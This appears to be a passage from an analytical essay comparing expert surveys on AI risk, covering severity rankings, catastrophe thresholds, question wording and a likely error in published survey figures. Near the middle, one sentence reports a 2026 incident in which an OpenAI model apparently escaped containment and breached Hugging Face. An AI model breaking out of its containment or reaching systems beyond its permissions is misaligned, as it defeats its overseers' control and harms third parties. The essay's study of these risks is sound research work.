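This helps because a specialist in privacy law may know little about biological weapons, but it makes the severity ranking harder to interpret. If false information scores higher than misalignment, this could be because experts expect it to do more harm, or because the people who study it are more pessimistic than those who study misalignment. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas.

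Everyone could choose from all 24 risks when naming their top concerns, so that ranking avoids the problem. Some of its results differ from the severity ranking. For example, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the top concerns but twentieth by severity. This may be because people outside the field overestimate this risk, or because they care about harms the severity scale captures poorly, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

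About 46% of the panel claimed expertise in misalignment, but only about 18% put it among their top three concerns. Most of these self-described experts therefore probably chose three other risks.

The panel as a whole may also have been more worried than other AI experts. Of the 826 people the organizers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form, which is likely to attract people who already think AI risk is important.

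### What counted as a catastrophe

The threshold for a catastrophe was much lower than in the surveys of existential risk. A pandemic that killed two million people would qualify, as would a financial loss of $100 billion. Some harms could reach that amount without any dramatic event. One participant thought that even with pragmatic measures, it would be hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would total $100 billion.

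This low threshold helps explain why the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Estimates from forecasting tournaments for the same period range from only 0.01% to 0.35%, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as around 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues also point out that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good track records do. Both explanations could be right, and there isn't enough data to tell how much each contributes.

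The top level has no upper limit, so it includes both a $100 billion loss and human extinction. A participant who thought misalignment had a 17% chance of causing a $100 billion loss would give the same answer as one who thought it had a 17% chance of killing everyone. Many safety researchers worry about misalignment because they think it could be permanent or fatal for all of humanity, so this difference is crucial to them, but we cannot tell from the study whether the panel agreed.

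The definitions may also have affected how misinformation was rated. In the democratic norms category, "widespread misinformation campaigns" are only a level 2 harm. To reach level 5 through its effects on public debate, misinformation would have to cause something like a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust. The ESPAI scenario required only that AI make false information easy to spread, so a person could have rated it an "extreme" concern in 2023 and still given misinformation a small chance of causing catastrophe in the Delphi study.

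The probabilities also can't be treated as shares of a total. The six in the table add up to about 107%, and the other 18 risks would take the sum far higher. One event can belong to several categories. For example, a misaligned system that designs a virus might count under misalignment and dangerous capabilities, and also under weapons if a person then released the virus. The high sum doesn't mean that a catastrophe is almost certain, because the same developments could cause many of these risks to happen together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability that at least one would happen.

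### The effect of pragmatic measures

The panel thought that practical measures would lower every risk. In relative terms, the probability of catastrophe fell most for competitive dynamics among the risks with published figures, as this comparison shows:

| Risk | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% to 7% | 58% |
| Misalignment | About 17% to 9% | 47% |
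| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% to 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% to 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% to 11% | 39% |

On these numbers, the panel expected affordable measures to remove almost half of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Some written comments were much less hopeful. One participant expected such measures to reduce the danger only slightly, and another said nobody has a unified theory of how AI systems come to have goals. Participants who wrote comments may have been more pessimistic than those who gave only numbers.

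The second scenario was also vague. Saeri and colleagues described it in one sentence, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies. Someone who pictured strict international rules would expect a larger reduction than someone who pictured voluntary company guidelines. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the panel thought misalignment could be reduced than it is of how much any particular policy would reduce it.

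Five risks stayed above 10%: power centralization, dangerous capabilities, environmental harm, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. Misalignment and false information did not. One participant called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies that build AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it.

The panel finished answering in November 2025. In July 2026, Axios reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's answers cannot reflect this incident, which could change how experts rate misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

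### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts new questions about AI every month to scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the main results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. These results cover the overall effects of AI and the speed of progress, but include no ranking of misinformation, misuse and loss of control.

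One question overlaps with the ESPAI's list. It asked how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters expected that ability to get worse. In the ESPAI, people interacting less with other humans ranked only eighth by "extreme" ratings. The results are compatible, because a person can expect a harm without thinking it will be large. Overall, 57.5% of experts on the panel expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States.

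The panel's forecasts may also explain why many experts rank loss of control low over short periods. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and expected this around 2050 if it happens. The definition required a commercially available system that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at a limited cost. Someone with these expectations has little reason to predict a takeover by 2030, however disastrous they think one would be.

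Early evidence suggests that the panel expected slower progress than has occurred on at least some measures. In one question, experts forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had also given an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, which is fewer than one and a half doublings from METR's result. If experts raise their estimates of how fast AI is improving, they may also rank loss of control higher in surveys that look only a few years ahead.

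## Comparing the ranking with the allocations

ML authors ranked misinformation first in 2023, while the safety researchers surveyed in 2021 attributed about half of the existential risk to AI takeover. But the two groups were given different lists of scenarios, and most of the ML authors' leading concerns have no counterpart among the safety researchers' categories.

### Matching the scenarios

The table pairs each scenario from the ESPAI with the closest category from the 2021 allocation.

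| Place by "extreme" | Scenario rated in 2023 | Closest 2021 category | Condition for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False information | None | Not existential as worded |
| 2 | Manipulation of public opinion | None | Not existential as worded |
| 3 | Authoritarian control | Misuse | The regime is permanent |
| 4 | Economic inequality | None | Not existential as worded |
| 5 | Dangerous groups making powerful tools | Misuse | Someone uses the tool and civilization never recovers |
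| 6 | Bias | None | Not existential as worded |
| 7 | Catastrophe from wrongly set goals | Superintelligence or influence-seeking systems | Humanity never recovers |
| 8 | Less contact between people | None | Not existential as worded |
| 9 | Automation leaving most people economically powerless | Other scenarios | People never regain their power |
| 10 | AI with wrong goals reducing humans' role | Influence-seeking systems or pursuit of the wrong measures | The loss of influence is permanent |
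| 11 | Automation making people struggle to find meaning | None | Not existential as worded |

Six of the ESPAI's eleven scenarios have no counterpart in the allocations, and the other five match only under a condition that the ESPAI did not state. The allocations include war, which matches nothing on the ESPAI's list.

Some of these pairings are debatable. The 2021 definition included some futures in which people survive, so a permanent loss of meaning could belong under "other scenarios". Catastrophe from wrongly set goals involves "a powerful AI system", which sounds more like superintelligence than many systems failing together. The scenario about humans' reduced role could match either of two categories, depending on whether people lose all their influence or only some. To prevent double counting, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told respondents to leave a catastrophe out of the wrong-measures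 category if it also fitted another takeover scenario. People who rated the ESPAI scenarios had no such rule.

Removing the six unmatched scenarios takes out three of the ML authors' top five: false information, manipulation of public opinion and inequality. The two misuse scenarios, authoritarian control and dangerous groups, then rank highest, ahead of both scenarios about AI with the wrong goals. Safety researchers, on average, gave takeover about half of the risk and gave war and misuse together less. The groups still differ after matching, but over misuse and misalignment rather than deepfakes.

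This remaining difference could be small or large. For each misuse scenario, 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme", while the published figures show only that the share for each wrong-goals scenario was between 30% and 71%.

### Whether one person could give both sets of answers

The gap may exist because the questions differ. The opening example of Ines, an invented researcher, showed that one person's concern ratings and allocation can rank scenarios differently. A stricter test is whether someone could answer this way and also give the ESPAI's median answer on extinction.

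Suppose that an ML author named Tomas rates his concern about false information as "extreme" and his concern about a catastrophe from wrongly set goals as "a little". He gives a 5% chance that AI will ever cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. He divides that 5% into 4 percentage points for loss of control, 0.7 for misuse and 0.3 for everything else. Loss of control therefore makes up 4 ÷ 5 = 80% of the risk he sees.

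These answers are consistent. The ratings cover the next thirty years, whereas the 5% estimate has no time limit. Tomas thinks there is a 1% chance of losing control of AI within thirty years, but he is almost certain that false information will do serious harm in that time.

Whether his ratings make sense depends on what he means by "concern". Suppose he expects AI-made falsehoods to kill a million people if they do serious harm, for example by turning people against vaccines, and a loss of control to kill all eight billion.

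| | False information | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm within thirty years | 95% | 1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths (chance × deaths) | 950,000 | 80 million |

If Tomas rates scenarios by how likely they are to do serious harm, false information comes first. If he rates them by expected deaths, loss of control comes first by a factor of more than 80, and his ratings are in the wrong order. To justify his ratings by expected deaths, he would have to put the chance of a fatal loss of control within thirty years below about 0.012%, roughly 1/340 of the 4% he gives it overall. That would be a strange belief if he shared the ML authors' combined forecast of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047.

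The difference between the questions can therefore explain the gap only if many ML authors rated concern by something other than expected deaths. They may have rated how likely a harm is, how visible it already is or how much attention society should give it, since "concern" can mean any of these. The claim by thezvi that respondents contradicted themselves makes sense if concern means expected harm, but not if it means likelihood.

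The public data allow a partial test of whether the ratings track expected harm. AI Impacts says it randomly assigned respondents to each part of the survey, mostly independently of the other parts. The survey asked about a quarter of respondents for the probability of a catastrophe through loss of control, so roughly 340 of the 1,345 people who rated the scenarios should also have answered that question. If those who answered 10% or more were no more likely than the rest to call wrongly set goals an "extreme" concern, the ratings would have little to do with expected harm. A strong relationship would make Tomas's pattern of answers look unusual.

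### Existential outcomes and ordinary harm

The stakes also differ, because an allocation counts only existential outcomes. A scenario's share of the existential risk depends on two probabilities:

share = (chance it happens × chance it then becomes existential) ÷ total existential risk

Three invented scenarios show how strongly the second probability can change the order. For simplicity, they don't overlap and there are no others.

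| Scenario | Chance it happens | Chance it then becomes existential | Existential risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information does serious harm | 95% | 0.02% | 0.019% | 2% |
| Attack with an engineered pathogen | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| AI systems escape human control | 2% | 50% | 1% | 89% |

The scenario most likely to happen has the smallest share of the existential risk.

The 2026 Delphi study provides evidence of this effect because it asked the same panel about both ordinary and catastrophic harm. False information ranked above misalignment by average severity but below it by probability of catastrophe. A stricter threshold for a catastrophe might have widened the gap.

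This explanation works well for misinformation, inequality and bias. It works less well for engineered pathogens and authoritarian control, which could also be existential. In the Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks ranked above misalignment even when the risks were ordered by probability of catastrophe. The stakes could still account for part of the difference, because misuse can be severe without being existential. A pathogen that kills a million people, or a dictatorship that falls after twenty years, would justify an "extreme" rating but add nothing to an allocation. Few people imagine an AI takeover as temporary, so concern about one is more likely to count toward both.

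One objection is that an allocation gives too little weight to harms that make other disasters worse. Suppose that half of the 0.1% risk from pathogens in the table exists only because false information has destroyed trust in health officials. Preventing false information would then reduce existential risk by 0.019 + 0.05 = 0.069 percentage points, or about 6% of the total, although the allocation gives it only 2%. The allocation assigns the whole pathogen risk to misuse because the catastrophe ends with misuse.

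*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should include less powerful AI systems, even those already in use. Small harms could also accumulate, each leaving society less able to cope with the next, until society permanently collapses after an event it would once have survived. An ML author who expects this could worry about misinformation because it could contribute to existential risk. The ESPAI did not ask about such chains of events, so we don't know how many ML authors had them in mind.

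### The effect of prior thought

The groups may also disagree about AI itself. Safety researchers have spent much more time on the arguments about takeover. If those arguments are persuasive, ML authors who have thought about the subject should be more worried than those who haven't.

AI Impacts asked respondents how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and gave an example for each of the five options. "A little" meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and "a lot" meant that they had thought about it enough to have their own views.

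The published results probably contain a mistake. Grace and colleagues compared 621 people who had given the subject little or very little thought with 1,113 who had given it a lot or a great deal. The preprint and the journal version both report that 34% of the first group and 71% of the second put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI above 10%.

The shares of 34% among respondents who had thought little about the subject and 71% among those who had thought a lot are hard to reconcile with the survey's overall result. Overall, 38% of 2,704 respondents, or about 1,025 people, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The two groups would already account for about 1,001 of them (0.34 × 621 + 0.71 × 1,113). That would leave only 20 to 30, or about 3%, of the remaining 970 or so respondents, most of whom had given the subject moderate thought. It is very unlikely that the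 share was so much lower in this middle group than in the other two.

Another table in the same appendix contradicts the figures. It gives a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes among people who had thought more, so at most half of them can have answered above 10%. Their median for extremely good outcomes is 15%, so at least half must have answered above 10%, but the published share is 41%.

Exchanging the 71% and the 41% resolves both problems:

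| Outcome given a chance of 10% or more | Little thought | A lot of thought, as published | A lot of thought, after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% | 71% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% | 41% |

The exchange would also leave about 37% of the remaining respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, which falls neatly between 34% and 41%. (The published table says "greater than 10%", but it probably means "10% or more". The median for extremely good outcomes among people who had thought little was exactly 10%, so 68% of them can't have answered above it.)

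AI Impacts similarly wrote in its 2025 FAQ that people who had thought a lot gave "similar and somewhat higher numbers". That fits 34% and 41% much better than 34% and 71%. But the caption in both versions of the article describes a substantial difference, so Grace and colleagues seem to have relied on the published figures when they wrote it. Anyone can settle the question by recalculating the shares from the anonymized answers.

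If the exchange is correct, prior thought made only a modest difference. The gap of 7 percentage points is about 2.9 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But most people in both groups still gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance.

The difference is somewhat clearer on the extinction questions, where ML authors who had thought a lot gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. The higher figure is close to the safety researchers' median of about 10% for all AI-related existential catastrophes in the 2021 survey, so ML authors who know the subject don't seem far from at least one sample of safety researchers on the size of the total risk.

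This does not prove that the arguments changed anyone's mind. Grace and colleagues caution that some people may think about the subject a lot because they were already worried. The group also includes everyone who called the subject a particular interest, about a quarter of the 1,113, and some of them may be safety researchers.

These figures also don't show how anyone would divide the risk. Grace and colleagues have not published the scenario ratings by how much raters had thought about the subject, but the dataset contains them. If the raters resembled the full sample, about 550 had thought a lot about the subject and about 310 had thought little about it. Those groups are large enough to detect a difference of roughly 7 percentage points in the share who found wrongly set goals a serious concern.

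Other surveys have asked different kinds of experts the same question, so wording can't explain any difference in their answers. In Severin Field's survey, safety researchers were far less likely than academics to agree that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Only about ten safety researchers answered, but the result is direct evidence that the two groups disagree about control.

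The two groups of experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament disagreed less about the total risk. Grace and colleagues report that the AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the 15 general existential risk experts gave 4.75%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Superforecasters gave 0.38%, so they differed from both expert groups far more than those groups differed from each other. However, the AI experts were not a sample of ML authors, and the question did not cover how extinction would happen.

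### Why the medians don't give a share for loss of control

Dividing the ESPAI's median for the control question (10%) by its median for all causes (5%) gives an impossible share of 200%.

The method would be unreliable even if it gave a believable number. Suppose that three people answer both questions consistently:

| Person | All causes | Loss of control | Share from loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
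| A | 2% | 2% | 100% |
| B | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| C | 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 2% | 80% |

Dividing the medians gives 2 ÷ 5 = 40%, although the median share is 80%. The calculation divides A's answer about loss of control by B's answer about all causes, and neither of them thinks the share is 40%.

In the ESPAI, no respondent saw both questions, so nobody can calculate individual shares from the data. The wording of the control question probably also raised the answers to it.

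Thezvi allows for people's preference for round numbers and thinks the "real" median is more like 8%. Using 8% for both questions would give a share of 100%, and a reader might conclude that ML authors attribute all of the risk to loss of control. That conclusion would be just as unjustified, because adjusting for round numbers doesn't correct the effect of the wording.

Means are better suited to this purpose. If two random samples answer consistently, dividing the mean for loss of control by the mean for all causes gives loss of control's share of the group's average risk, even though different people answered. But the 2023 means were 19.4% and 16.2%, which gives 120%, and a share can't exceed 100%. We can't correct for the wording because we don't know how large its effect was. The published answers are consistent with ML authors attributing half of the risk to loss of control, or all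 of it. If they attributed half, a mean of 16.2% for all causes would imply 8.1% for loss of control, and the wording would have to account for the other 11.3 points. If they attributed all of it, the wording would have to account for only 3.2 points.

### Three ways to read the gap

The ranking may mean that ML authors consider misuse and social harm more important than loss of control. Thezvi read it roughly this way when he complained that their worries were in the wrong places, although he also suggested other explanations. AI Impacts has written that, anecdotally, AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues than about extinction.

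Several results support this. The misuse scenarios rank above the wrong-goals scenarios even after matching, and ML authors considered power-seeking the least likely of eleven traits in future AI systems. Only 31% of them thought that working on Stuart Russell's problem of wrongly specified goals was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% thought it was less valuable. Asked about people's concerns over future risks from AI, 55% said that these were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. (That question did not say which concerns, so some respondents may have been thinking of exaggerated fears about jobs or robots.)

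When asked what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% of ML authors chose a slower rate and 38% a faster one. Thezvi argues that the lack of a clear preference for slowing down makes sense for people who expect HLMI to be decades away, so the answers may reflect their timelines more than which dangers they fear.

The control question is the main problem for this reading. A group that considered loss of control a minor danger would probably not give it a median probability of 10%. The wording may have influenced some respondents, but 51% answered 10% or more, and the wording alone is unlikely to have moved so many people from near zero.

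Alternatively, the two groups might largely agree if they answered the same questions. Grace and colleagues partly support this, concluding that concern about existential risk is "widely held within the AI research community", and thezvi calls it mainstream in the field. Neither claims that ML authors would divide the risk as safety researchers do.

There is a fairly strong case that ML authors and safety researchers see the risk similarly. ML authors who had thought a lot about the subject gave a total risk close to the one safety researchers gave in the 2021 survey. In the ESPAI, 70% said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. Safety researchers assigned about half of the risk to scenarios other than takeover, and many of those surveyed in 2026 wanted more work on people using AI to seize power. The 2021 categories do not include misinformation, so if ML authors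 were asked to divide a catastrophe among them, their answers might look quite similar to those of the safety researchers.

Two groups can agree on the total risk and still divide it very differently. The safety researchers in Rob Bensinger's survey gave misalignment a median probability of 30%, three times the ML authors' median for the control question. Bensinger's question covered a wider range of bad futures, which may explain part of the difference. Differences in the questions are less likely to explain Field's results on turning off AI systems, because everyone responded to the same statement. The two groups therefore seem unlikely to agree fully, even if asked identical questions.

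A more cautious reading is that the data are too limited to settle how the ranking and the allocations compare. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings don't distinguish scenarios respondents think are likely from those they think would be disastrous. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Jonas Schuett advised readers to take the allocation "with a grain of salt" and to treat the results only as "signposts". Thezvi wanted future surveys to measure how respondents' expectations about the future relate to their worries. One reader of his post argued that such inconsistent answers mainly show which camp respondents feel they belong to.

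Much of the support for this reading comes from the effects of question wording. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Grace and colleagues report that 64% disagreed. In the ESPAI that same year, the median ML author who received the control question gave a 10% chance to an even worse outcome. The ESPAI question had no deadline, and the two surveys covered different fields, but these differences may not fully explain such a large gap. People who reject a risk as implausible when asked to agree or disagree may still give it a substantial probability when asked for a number.

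The two groups' shares of the risk can't be compared, because ML authors have never divided the risk and safety researchers have never rated the eleven scenarios. But the possible explanations for the groups' differences are not equally likely. The Delphi results make the difference in stakes a convincing explanation for misinformation's lead. No comparable evidence explains why ML authors ranked misuse above misalignment, and real disagreement is more plausible there.
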